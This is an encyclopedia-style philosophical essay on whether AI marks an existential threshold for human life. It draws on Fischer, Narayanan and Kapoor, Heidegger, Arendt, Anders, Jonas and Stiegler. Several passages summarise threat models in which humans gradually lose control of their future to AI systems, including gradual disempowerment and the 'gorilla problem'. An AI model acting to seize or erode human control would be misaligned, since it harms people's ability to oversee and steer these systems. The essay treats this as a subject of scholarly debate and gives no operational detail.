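# Whether AI is an existential threshold for civilisation

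## What it would mean for AI to be a threshold

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as reading a contract, planning a journey or proving a theorem. Since late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, philosophers, politicians and engineers have argued about how deep a change AI brings. Some hold that AI is an existential threshold, a point after which the basic conditions of human life have changed irreversibly. Others hold that AI, however important, changes human life in the way earlier technologies did.

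Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister from 1998 to 2005, wrote in *Is AI a Master or Slave?* (2023), within a year of ChatGPT's release, that humanity is "stepping over the AI threshold" and that the passage from a human-centred civilisation to a machine-dominated one might end with no humans in it. He compared people and AI to the master and slave described by the German philosopher Hegel. The master commands and enjoys, while the slave does the work, learns through it how to shape the world, and one day frees himself.

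The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue for treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of an economy and change how other things are done. They expect the effects to be profound but slow, because people and organisations take a long time to adapt.

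### AI in December 2026

AI has advanced considerably since both texts were written. Most of today's prominent systems are built on a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next and that its developers then train further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. An AI agent is a system of this kind that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, the web or other tools. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR, which measures this ability, originally used mostly tasks that took human contractors eight hours or less, but its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that rapid progress made longer ones necessary. ChatGPT alone has over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures reported by Bloomberg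 and relayed in DoNews's Chinese-language article *ChatGPT's Weekly Users Exceed 1.2 Billion* (2026). The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

### Three claims that often travel together

Fischer's column contains at least three predictions. He reports the common view that AI will change "our whole way of life", down to how people learn and deal with each other. He expects machines to become able to push humans into second place. He also thinks humans might disappear or, if they survive, end up "completely marginalized". More generally, AI may change what it is to be human, end human control of the future, or end human life. People confuse these possibilities partly because "existential" has more than one meaning. "Existential risk" refers to human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, while in philosophy "existential"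 more often concerns the character of human existence.

The three claims are separate, and a short case for each is enough to show it.

AI could cause human extinction without taking control from people or first changing much about how they live. For example, a small group might use an obedient AI to design a disease that kills everyone. Extinction would also end human control, so the claim about control is a separate one only if it means that control passes from people to AI systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow for this kind of extinction, observing that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. They also hold that anyone predicting extinction must do more than show that AI can do great damage. Human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, so the argument must explain why intervention, survival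 and adaptation would all fail.

People could also survive but lose control of their future. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, describes what AI researchers call the gorilla problem: the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line, and gorillas now live on terms that humans set. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI seeks power, because machines become the more competitive choice for work, decisions, art and even companionship. Because humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines its control of the future as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that decide what future it gets. People could lose that capacity through a long series of decisions to hand control to machines, even if each decision was sensible in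 its own setting.

The people in such a world might be rich, and they would still be born, quarrel, bring up children and die. Most people who ever lived had little say in where their civilisation was heading, and they were no less human for it. But someone who thinks that a share in public affairs is part of a human life will say that these people have lost more than control. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could plausibly lead to extinction, which links the two outcomes causally but does not make them the same.

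In the remaining case, humanity survives and keeps control, but AI changes what it is to be human. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes this case in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023). People regularly judge whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. As they hand these decisions to algorithms, they get less practice, and he expects them to get worse at judging. Recommendation systems also leave less room for happy accidents. In his account, humanity survives these changes, but its way of existing is poorer. People could still choose to take the decisions back.

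In the same essay, Eisikovits dismissed the fear of catastrophe, arguing that AI systems only carried out specific tasks and could not plan towards their own goals. That reason no longer holds now that AI agents can do tasks that would take a person a day, but his argument about judgement does not depend on it.

### The human condition and human nature

"What it is to be human" can refer to human nature or to the human condition. Human nature, if there is such a thing, is the set of traits a creature must have to be human. The human condition is the set of circumstances under which people live: birth, death, dependence on a world of human-made things, and life among others.

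The distinction comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) illustrated it with the most radical change she could imagine, a human migration to another planet. The migrants would live under conditions of their own making, and labour, work, action and thought as we know them would no longer make sense, but the migrants would still be human. Arendt was sceptical about human nature, and wrote that for people to define their own would be "like jumping over our own shadows".

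A writer who calls AI a threshold has to show only that it alters the conditions of human life, not that it alters human nature. The claim therefore isn't refuted by replying that people will go on loving and envying one another as they always have. But Arendt also held that whatever enters into a lasting relationship with human life becomes a condition of it. By that standard the plough and the wristwatch both changed the human condition, and calling AI a threshold would be true but uninteresting. The claim is worth arguing about only if it concerns the basic conditions listed above.

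### Four marks of a threshold

Four features help identify such a change: breadth, depth, speed and reversibility. They build on *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), which uses the economic history of technology to work out what people could mean by calling AI "transformative".

Breadth is the number of areas of life that a technology affects. Electricity changed nearly all of them.

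Depth is whether the basic conditions of life change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a related idea, extremity, which is the size of a change relative to its period. They place the agricultural and industrial revolutions at the top of their scale, where change appears in measures of human progress and well-being, such as economic output and physical health. Electricity and the internal combustion engine rank lower. An extreme change may not be deep, since output per person could double again without changing birth, death or life among others.

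Speed is how long the change takes. On the whole, AI has spread fast. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (2026). (AFP's figure for Facebook, in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), is six years.) Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI can spread through existing information technology, and that a rapid rise would leave employers less time to find new uses for the workers it displaces. Still, speed is probably the weakest of the four marks, since it mostly determines how well people can respond. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering over much of the world, and few would deny that it changed the conditions of life. *AI Is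 Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly objects that a gradual arrival does not show that a technology is normal.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" when even a motivated group could not undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Dependence can make a change irreversible, as with electricity, since switching it off now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. So can a lasting change in incentives, as with nuclear weapons, which altered the calculations of every great power. But irreversibility alone does not make a change a threshold, because minor changes can be irreversible too. The world is stuck with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent, even though many people think its layout is poor.

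Fischer thought in 2023 that people could still stop or even reverse the effects of AI, "at least in principle". He doubted that they would, because past experience and the way research develops suggested to him that AI would keep gaining momentum. He added later in the column that rivalry between states may leave people little choice but to embrace it. His doubt matters more on the practical test than the possibility in principle, because the test is whether those who wanted to turn back could do so against everyone who did not.

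The smartphone shows how the marks work together. It is very broad, since people use it for work, friendship, shopping, maps and news, and it spread within about a decade. It is moderately reversible, since a person can give it up, though less easily where their bank and employer both insist on an app. It was a large change but not a threshold, because it scores low on depth. It has changed how people spend time with one another, perhaps a great deal, but they still live among other people, in a world of made things, for one lifetime.

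Nuclear weapons are almost the reverse case. They arrived within a few years, and nobody can unlearn how to make them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class them as narrow because they transformed war and international relations but left most of economic life unchanged. Their depth is harder to judge. Arendt wrote that, in political terms, the modern world "was born with the first atomic explosions", and there is a good case that she was right. Since 1945 everyone has had to reckon, for the first time, with a human decision that might end humanity, even though daily life looks much the same. Humanity crossed a threshold in the 1940s if a standing possibility of that kind counts as a basic condition, but not if only actual changes in how people live count. The same choice comes up whenever someone argues that the mere risk of an AI catastrophe already makes AI a threshold.

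### The instrumental view of technology

An older assumption about technology underlies much of the disagreement. This is the instrumental view, which holds that technologies are neutral means to ends that people choose. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) calls it the standard modern view, one that most people hold without thinking about it. He illustrates it with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", which treats a gun as a tool that can serve a bank robber or a police officer.

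Feenberg finds two assumptions in the view that technology is a tool, namely that technology is neutral and that humans control it. He sorts the rival views by which of these they reject. Determinists accept that technology is neutral but think that technical advance drives history and societies adapt to it. The group Feenberg calls critical theorists thinks humans can control technology but denies that it is neutral, so that choosing a technology means choosing among ways of life. Substantivists reject both assumptions. They think technology is more like a religion than like money. Money seems to serve any way of life, but taking up a religion means taking up a particular way of life, and substantivists think the same is true of taking up modern technology.

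Feenberg's test case is late nineteenth-century Japan. Its government imported Western machinery strictly as a tool for Japanese goals, but the machinery soon seemed to be undermining the values it was meant to serve. Feenberg adds that it is still disputed whether this happened, because Japan remains a somewhat distinctive society.

If the instrumental view is right, AI cannot take anyone across a threshold by itself, though people might still use it to cross one, as in the case of the engineered disease. Most writers who see a threshold dispute one of the view's two assumptions, control and neutrality. Fischer disputes control because he fears that humans and their tools will swap roles, while Eisikovits argues that the tool isn't neutral because using it changes the user, whatever the user wanted it for.

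### The threshold view and the continuity view

The threshold view is any view that AI is a point of no return for the basic conditions of human life, and the continuity view is any view that AI changes life as earlier technologies did. Someone can hold either view and expect the effects of AI to be good or bad.

Fischer is pessimistic about the threshold, and Al-Rodhan (2026) largely is too. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, he warns that humans may be the first species to engineer the end of its own primacy, though he thinks they still have the chance to choose otherwise. The Berggruen Institute's *Noema V* (2024), a magazine issue devoted to the theme, is far more hopeful. It presents superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, as one of several thresholds in an "evolutionary leap" that humans help to create and that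 could, if they handle it well, also serve other species and the planet.

People who expect continuity also include both optimists and pessimists. The optimists expect AI to resemble electricity, with large benefits after decades of rebuilding factories, offices and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor are more guarded than that comparison suggests. They think technology can have effects its users don't intend. Nobody could have predicted the effects of cars and social media from the technology alone, and they think AI companions and the delusions people call "AI psychosis" have already surprised most observers. They also say their expectations for jobs are at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. A pessimist can expect continuity and still think some of the damage will last. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian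 governments against dissent, and they think whether that happens depends more on politics than on the technology.

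## Heidegger, Arendt, Anders and Jonas on technology and the human condition

Much current writing about AI and the human condition draws on four German philosophers: Martin Heidegger and three of his students from the 1920s, Hannah Arendt, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas. Arendt and Jonas became friends as students, and Arendt and Anders married in 1929 and divorced in 1937. The three students were Jewish and fled Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi Party. After the war, all four wrote about how technology was changing human life, and each thought the instrumental view of technology could not account for what had happened.

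### Heidegger on enframing

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger grants that the instrumental view of technology is correct, since power stations and jet aircraft are means to ends. But he thinks this view leaves out how the world comes to look like a collection of means.

Heidegger argues that the essence of technology, what makes it what it is, is not itself a machine, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree. He looks for this essence in the act of making. A silversmith who makes a chalice for a religious rite brings together the silver, the shape of a chalice and the rite it will serve, and so lets something appear that wasn't there before. Heidegger calls this revealing. The Greek word *techne*, from which "technology" comes, covered the fine arts as well as the craftsman's skill, and up to Plato's time it was linked with the word for knowledge.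 For Heidegger, then, technology is primarily a way in which things are revealed to people, and only secondarily equipment.

According to Heidegger, modern technology is distinctive in demanding that nature supply energy for people to extract and store. The old windmill turned when the wind blew and stored no energy, whereas land with coal under it now appears as a coal deposit. His best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge had joined the river's banks for hundreds of years without changing the river, but the plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure, so what the Rhine now is depends on what the power station needs. Heidegger allows that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something for tour groups sent by the holiday industry to inspect.

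Heidegger calls whatever is kept ready for use "standing reserve". An airliner waiting on the runway looks like an object, but it is there only to be on call for transport. "Enframing" is his name for the way of seeing that turns everything, including people, into standing reserve. He points to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now works for paper makers, whether he knows it or not.

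The "danger" Heidegger describes is that people may come to see themselves as standing reserve while imagining they are lords of the earth, and that the habit of ordering everything may drive out every other way things could appear to them. A world that had solved all its safety problems, including accidents and weapons, could still be in this danger. His essay is therefore about the character of human existence and offers almost no guidance on survival.

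He then quotes the poet Hölderlin, who wrote that where danger is, "the saving power" grows also. Enframing hides that it is only one way of revealing. Someone who notices this is no longer wholly inside it, and has also noticed that things need people to show themselves at all. Trying to regain control of technology won't produce this insight, because the will to master things is itself part of enframing. Heidegger looks to art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, but he doesn't promise that art can provide it.

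Heidegger's contrast between modern and older technology is the easiest step in his argument to test, and it is weaker than he suggests. Medieval millers dammed streams into ponds to have power when they wanted it, and slave traders priced people as stock long before anyone built a turbine. A defender can plausibly reply that such cases used to be isolated, whereas now everything is treated this way, but that makes enframing a matter of degree. The concept is also blunt. In a 1949 lecture that the essay grew out of, Heidegger called mechanised farming the same in essence as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers, which misses what matters most about both. Later critics object more generally that these thinkers treat technology as one thing.

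### From cybernetics to AI

In September 1966 Heidegger gave an interview to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, which published it in 1976, days after his death. When the interviewers asked what now took philosophy's place, he answered "cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The philosopher Howard Caygill treats this as a view Heidegger had settled on well before the interview. It follows from the 1954 essay, where Heidegger wrote that physics would always require nature to remain "orderable as a system of information". Once the sciences describe cells, minds and economies as systems that steer themselves by information, philosophers are no longer needed to ask what a cell or a mind is.

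Heidegger predicted that cybernetics would take the place of philosophy. Cybernetics instead faded as a separate discipline, while universities still have philosophy departments. His prediction was fairly accurate about vocabulary, however, since people now describe almost anything, including themselves, in terms of inputs, feedback and processing.

A language model closely fits Heidegger's 1954 description of modern technology. In his account, technology unlocks energy, transforms it, stores it, distributes it and switches it about. Developers do much the same with writing. They take letters, poems and court judgments as raw material, extract a general ability from them, store it as numbers and supply it on demand. A public library also stores writing, but it keeps each work intact.

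Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), places AI in a series of technologies that begins with nuclear weapons and continues through gene editing. He argues that recognising how close the arms race had brought humanity to extinction helped states reach a simple answer, which was never to use nuclear weapons again. No such agreement exists for the newest technologies, and he describes a surge of foreboding about them.

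Thomson asks what the foreboding reveals, using Heidegger's distinction between fear, which has an object such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which has none and reflects a sense of no longer being at home in the world. If the foreboding about AI is partly anxiety, fixing one fault after another won't remove it. He recommends stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once and thinking about how technology is changing the people who use it. The promise in his title lies in a kind of thinking that stays open to possibilities that don't yet fit the current picture of the world and helps bring them about.

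The nuclear example also counts against Heidegger. To the extent that generals and diplomats kept the peace, they did so with treaties, telephone lines and threats, the kind of management of means that he thought beside the point. Heidegger would answer that they dealt with lethal machines but left the real danger unchanged. Still, a reader who worries mainly about survival will prefer their approach, and Thomson himself thinks nuclear anxiety should never fade entirely while people can still choose to use the weapons.

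### Arendt on labour, work and action

Arendt approaches technology through people's everyday activities. She divides active life into labour, work and action, and links each to a condition under which people live.

For Arendt, labour meets the body's needs and never finishes, because people eat the bread they bake and have to bake again. Its condition is life itself. Work makes things that last, such as tables, houses and cathedrals, which together form a world that outlives its makers. Its condition is worldliness, people's dependence on this made world. Action begins something new among other people, as when someone calls a strike or founds a town. Its condition is plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth and inhabit the world". If people were copies of one model, she argues, nobody would need to act, since a general law of behaviour would cover everyone.

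Arendt roots action in what she calls natality, the fact that people are born. Each birth brings a stranger into the world who can start something nobody expected. Nobody can control what that person starts, because other people respond in their own ways. In her introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Human Condition*, Margaret Canovan warns against reading the book as a call for humanity to take charge of its future. On Arendt's account, there is no single "humanity" that could do so, only many people who can make promises to one another and forgive one another when things go wrong.

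Arendt opens *The Human Condition* with the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which she ranks "second in importance to no other, not even to the splitting of the atom". She was struck that people greeted it with relief, as a first step out of humanity's "imprisonment to the earth". She thought attempts to create life in a test tube and to lengthen it far beyond a hundred years showed the same wish to exchange life as people receive it for something they have made themselves.

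This leads her to worry about thinking machines. Physicists can now state truths in mathematics and prove them by building things that work, yet they cannot put those truths into ordinary speech. People can make sense together only of what they can talk about, and politics consists of talk, so a power that nobody can talk about falls outside politics. If this gap between knowledge and speech lasted, she writes, "we would indeed need artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking", and people would become slaves of their know-how more than of their machines.

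Arendt put this as a conditional, and her argument is weakest where it moves from what people can't explain to what they can't discuss. Citizens argued for decades about nuclear weapons without understanding the physics, because they understood what a bomb does to a city. AI strengthens her argument in one respect. When a model recommends refusing someone parole, there may be nobody who can follow the reasons, yet the prisoner's lawyer has to argue about them.

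The prologue's other theme is automation, which Arendt expected to empty the factories within a few decades. People have dreamed of freedom from toil throughout recorded history, and a few have always enjoyed it. Arendt worried that automation would bring this freedom after the modern age had taught everyone, even presidents and kings, to think of whatever they did as a job, and had done away with any class that still knew what else to do with a free life. The result would be "a society of laborers without labor", whose members had lost the only activity they still knew.

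This argument depends on people having lost the other activities, and that claim looks overstated. Plenty of retired people garden, sing in choirs and sit on parish councils. (Arendt's models of a free life were citizens of ancient Athens, whose leisure depended on slaves.) A weaker version of her point still holds. A society that honours people mainly for their jobs will hurt them by taking those jobs away, even if it pays them well.

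Late in *The Human Condition*, Arendt also describes a different ending, in which people keep their jobs but it doesn't matter who does them. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013) discusses this passage, in which the society of job holders requires only "a sheer automatic functioning" of its members. The only decision left to individuals is to let go of their individuality. In this account, the loss comes from people behaving like machines, and it could happen without intelligent machines.

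### Anders on shame, imagination and the electric brain

Anders published the first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of Man*, in 1956 and the second in 1980. The first full English translation of the first volume was due in December 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). The delay helps explain why he is less famous than the other three, although a review in Against the Current (2026) reports that people now treat him as a fundamental thinker for the present.

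The book begins with a visit Anders and a friend made to an exhibition of machinery in California in 1942. As soon as the machines started up, the friend fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the man was ashamed that his hands were such clumsy, old-fashioned equipment. He called the feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for human beings. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains that a person can feel this shame without being watched. It includes a wish to be like the machine, which was not born and which engineers can repair, replace and improve.

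The writer Nicholas Carr, quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, gives Anders's explanation for why people feel shame rather than pride before machines, even though human beings built them. On this account, industry now does so much of the designing and making that hardly anyone can see a product as their own achievement. The products are "simply there". A programmer who watches a model finish a week's work in an afternoon may well feel outclassed, and it won't help much to be told that humans built the model.

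Anders argues in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) that people can now make and do more than they can imagine or feel, a mismatch known as the Promethean gap. He calls the modern person an inverted Faust, because Goethe's Faust suffered from having boundless feelings but finite power, whereas people now have immense power and small feelings. On this account, a crime becomes easier to commit as it grows larger. Most people would recoil from murdering one man, he writes, but they have fewer scruples about shooting a hundred and none about bombing a city, because a city full of dead people "remains a mere word to us".

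Experiments support part of this. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people gave more money to help one named hungry girl than to relieve the hunger of millions described by statistics. But a limit of this kind is presumably part of human psychology and much older than the hydrogen bomb. Technology has increased how much one person can do while still feeling so little.

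Anders was fascinated by Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who flew in support of the Hiroshima raid. According to Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, helping to drop the bomb disturbed Eatherly no more than any other task would have. The two men later wrote to each other for years.

Anders derives what he calls blindness to the apocalypse from this gap. People know that humanity can destroy itself but fear this far too little. A review in The Conversation stresses his view that unquestioning faith in science and progress hides the catastrophe. In the hydrogen bomb essay, Anders puts more weight on the division of labour. So many people contribute small steps to a bomb that no step is decisive, and people who each do a decent job may together kill everyone. His remedy is to train the imagination through exercises, much as monks train the soul. He admits that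 the capacity to feel may be fixed, but thinks a moralist must demand that people try anyway.

It is unclear whether Anders's diagnosis fits AI. He saw too little fear, whereas Thomson sees a great deal of anxiety about technology. An admirer of Anders could reply that people talk about extinction and then go back to their email, which is the blindness he meant. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both calm and worry then count as evidence for it.

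His most useful case for the present is the one about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American-led forces at the start of the Korean War. As Political Theology Network retells it, MacArthur lost his power over strategic decisions to an "electronic brain", which was to calculate on the basis of all the data, or at any rate all the data that one could feed to it. As history this is doubtful. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly opposing the policy of keeping the war limited, and standard accounts give no computer a part in the decision. (MacArthur went on to become chairman of Remington Rand, a company that sold computers.)

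Even so, the case shows how responsibility can disappear without anyone intending it. In the hydrogen bomb essay, Anders describes how this happens with what he calls "electronic oracles". Someone gives the machine a situation made up of factors a, b, c and so on, and it calculates the most advantageous means. The calculation leaves out whatever nobody can enter as a factor, including whether the goal is right and whether the world will still exist afterwards. What a person ought to do becomes "merely the correct chess move". The operators defer to the answer because doubting it would mean doubting the whole principle on which they live, and nobody has a bad conscience because no step required anyone to use their conscience.

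One step in this argument is dated, because the machines of 1956 took only numbers, while a language model takes words, and an officer could type in that a war is unjust. The deference at the end is less dated, since it doesn't depend on what kind of machine gives the answer. But if the participants are mere hands, and a hand cannot have a conscience, it is unclear whom Anders is reproaching. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* replies that he never excused human beings, himself included, and always left room for someone to begin differently. One hopes he meant that, but the hydrogen bomb essay states the opposite more forcefully.

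### Jonas on responsibility for the future

Hans Jonas asked how people should respond to modern technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he starts from the claim that earlier ethics suited actions with a short reach. A man who cheated his neighbour or fed a beggar could see most of what followed. Earlier ethics also assumed that nature needed no human care and that human beings stayed what they were. Jonas argues that these assumptions no longer hold, because the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, last for centuries and accumulate, and some of them may alter human beings themselves.

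Jonas proposes a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" on earth. He contrasts it with the imperative of Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could will the principle of an action as a law for everybody. Jonas points out that a person can will, without contradiction, that the present generation live splendidly and be the last. Kant's test doesn't rule this out, so the duty to ensure that there are people in the future needs its own basis. Jonas finds one in the newborn child, whose mere existence obliges those nearby to care for it. He also offers a metaphysical argument, which fewer readers accept, that nature contains purposes and that purpose is good. He holds that people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity.

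The rule covers both senses of "existential" because it includes the word "genuine". A policy would break it by killing everyone, or by leaving alive creatures who had lost what makes a life human.

Jonas proposes a heuristics of fear for recognising what is at stake. He argues that people recognise an evil more readily than a good, and often learn what they value only when they imagine losing it, as someone may hardly think about health until they fall ill. The first duty is therefore to imagine a technology's long-range effects, and the second is to let oneself feel the fear they warrant. This is close to the training that Anders wanted. Jonas adds that when the stakes are this high and the forecasts conflict, the forecast of doom should count for more than the forecast of bliss, because a society that passes up a great benefit can still look for another, but not after a final loss. He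 also thinks large technologies gather momentum, so that people are free when they take the first step and much less free at the next.

An obvious objection to Jonas's rule is that it would forbid almost everything. People can imagine almost any invention ending in disaster, and inaction can also lead to disaster. Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to the precautionary principle, a close relative of Jonas's rule in environmental law. He argued that because there are risks on all sides, the strong form of the principle forbids both action and inaction.

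Jonas has a fair reply to the first half. His rule covers only bets that stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole, and most inventions, from vaccines to trams, don't do that. He answers the other half by distinguishing between improving life and rescuing it. He allows a statesman to stake everything to avert the destruction of his people, but allows nobody to stake humanity merely to improve a tolerable life. That would rule out risking extinction for the sake of faster growth. It is unclear how the rule applies when people want AI as a defence against some other mortal danger, such as an engineered plague, because then there is a forecast of doom on each side and someone has to weigh how likely each one is. The rule also needs to require a minimum of plausibility, because otherwise the most lurid forecast would always prevail.

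Jonas wondered whether a well-informed tyranny might impose the necessary restraint better than a democracy, and critics have faulted him for this. Arendt would probably have agreed with them because, on her account, a tyranny that protected human life by ending free action would destroy part of what it was protecting.

### The four thinkers and research on existential risk

The academic study of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to found in the early 2000s, developed largely without drawing on these books. Kim Caspar Hecker reads the field through Heidegger, Arendt and Anders in a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018). Researchers in the field come from physics, computer science, law, economics and many other disciplines, but few come from history or political theory. Hecker thinks this is why they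 believe that hardly anyone has worked on their questions before, although the post-war philosophers wrote at length about technology, value and human agency.

Hecker's more interesting charge is that existential risk research turns the future of humanity into "a technological optimisation problem", in which researchers measure possible futures against what technology could make possible. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development", lends itself to this reading. In Heidegger's terms, people trying to save humanity would then be treating it as a reserve of potential to secure and develop. Hecker pays particular attention to fears about AI, where the question of what humans are for is hardest to avoid.

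The charge does not show that the risks are unreal, and it would be a poor reason to stop working on them. A person can treat humanity's survival as an engineering problem and still know that survival isn't all that matters. But Hecker's comparison does show that a definition of the risk already contains a view of what a good human future would be, whether or not the people who wrote the definition have argued for that view.

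### Why both sides can claim these texts

A good deal in Heidegger supports the continuity view. He dates the physics that prepared the way for enframing to the seventeenth century, before the machines of the eighteenth, and insists that the way of seeing came first. If he is right, AI may complete a change that began some four hundred years ago rather than start a new one. He also denies that machines are autonomous, since each has its place only within a larger ordering.

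A defender of the threshold view can point to a different sentence in the same essay, where Heidegger says people never become mere standing reserve because they drive technology forward and so take part in the ordering. Heidegger didn't consider the possibility that AI agents could take over most of that work, deciding what to extract, build and supply. If they did, his reason would no longer hold.

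Arendt's text is similarly divided. She writes that automation puts "a fundamental aspect of the human condition" at stake, by which she means the bondage of labour. A technology that ended that bondage would be a threshold by her own measure. Yet later in the book she calls the "electronic brains" of her day substitutes for human labour power, like other machines, and says they are unable to build a world. She also thinks that the conditions of life never condition people absolutely, and that as long as children are born, somebody may begin something no system has allowed for.

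Anders seems to be the firmest believer in a threshold. He writes that the hydrogen bomb reduces all earlier history to prehistory and has made human beings into a new species. That would put the threshold in the early 1950s, when the first hydrogen bombs went off, so AI could be a threshold only if there can be more than one. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, by Christian Fuchs, points out that Anders openly used exaggeration as a method, so it would be unwise to take "new species" literally. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) notes that he was not nostalgic and thought artificiality natural to human beings. According to Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations*, he defined the human being as unfinished and indeterminate.

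Critics of technology are often accused of assuming a fixed human nature. In *Here Be Monsters*, which The Conversation reviewed, Richard King argues that such criticism has declined because it relies on an idea of human nature that universities have given up. One can say that a technology corrupts people only if one knows what they would be without it. Anders and Arendt both declined to supply a fixed human nature, so the complaint doesn't apply directly to them. But people with no fixed nature might adapt to AI as they adapted to writing, and Anders and Arendt then have to explain why that would be a loss.

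Jonas gives the continuity view a general rule, since he treats nuclear weapons, pollution and genetic engineering as cases of one long extension of human power, to which AI would be a late addition. He also shows what is at stake in the threshold view, since "genuine human life" needs protection only if people can lose it for good. Someone who accepts his rule can decide what to do without settling which view is true, because a serious forecast that AI is a threshold is enough to put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

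## The view that humans have always been shaped by their tools

A line of German and French thinkers that began in the 1870s has argued that humans have always owed their humanity to their tools. People who call AI a threshold often have in mind an earlier life in which people used machines without owing their humanity to them. If the German and French thinkers are right, AI cannot end that life because it never existed. This is probably the best philosophical case for the continuity view.

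### From projected organs to a shared origin

The German geographer Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that tools are projections of human organs. A hammer copies the forearm and fist, a hook the bent finger, and a bowl the hollow of the hand. Kapp thought inventors mostly did this without noticing, and that people then learned about their bodies from what they had made, as anatomists came to understand the eye through the camera obscura. His account makes technology thoroughly human, but it assumes the human body was complete before there were tools, and it does not easily explain the wheel, which resembles no organ.

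In 1940 the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen argued, following the eighteenth-century writer Johann Gottfried Herder, that human beings are deficient animals. They have no fur or claws, few reliable instincts and a long, helpless childhood, so they survive only by making a second nature of clothes, weapons and customs. On this view, people could not return to a purer state by giving up technology, because they would die without it.

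Human ancestors probably used tools before they became physically weak, not after, as Gehlen thought. The weak, naked creature he describes, which needs tools, would have died out before it invented any. More likely, human ancestors could survive with weak jaws because they already cut and cooked their food.

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan argued in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65) that upright walking and tools came before the large human brain. In 1959, in what is now Tanzania, Mary Leakey had found stone tools around the skull of an upright creature with a very small brain. He concluded that "it all began with the feet". In his account, upright walking freed the hands, and once the hands did the grasping, the mouth was free for speech. The large brain came later and benefited from these changes more than it caused them. Anthropologists now credit Leakey's tools to a different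 species, but later finds support the general order. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (Pavanini, 2024) cites stone tools from Kenya that are about 3.3 million years old, which would make technology older than the genus *Homo*, dated to around 2.8 million years ago.

In *Technics and Time, 1* (1998, first published in French in 1994), Bernard Stiegler drew on this prehistory for a thesis about what a human being is. He argued for originary technicity, the view that humans and tools came into being together, so there was never a human being without technology. The book's subtitle refers to the Greek myth in which Epimetheus gives fur, speed and claws to the animals and forgets to keep anything for humans, so his brother Prometheus has to steal fire for them.

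Stiegler's main argument is that tools give humans a third kind of memory, outside the body, in addition to their genes and what they learn during their lives. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, but when someone chips a flint, the gesture leaves a shape that outlasts the maker and that the next person can copy. For early humans, the pattern of a hand-axe survived in existing hand-axes, and makers followed that pattern more than they directed it. Stiegler calls the build-up of this memory "epiphylogenesis". Because of it, each person is born into a past they never lived through, held in tools and later in writing, and has to start from there.

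Stiegler makes a similar argument about foresight. The earliest pebble tools needed a single kind of blow, whereas a type of stone point that Neanderthals made needed at least six series of operations in strict order. In his account, the ability to plan such work developed together with flint tools and the brain, rather than before them. He therefore sees tools as part of what made the body human, and not only as extensions of a body that was already human.

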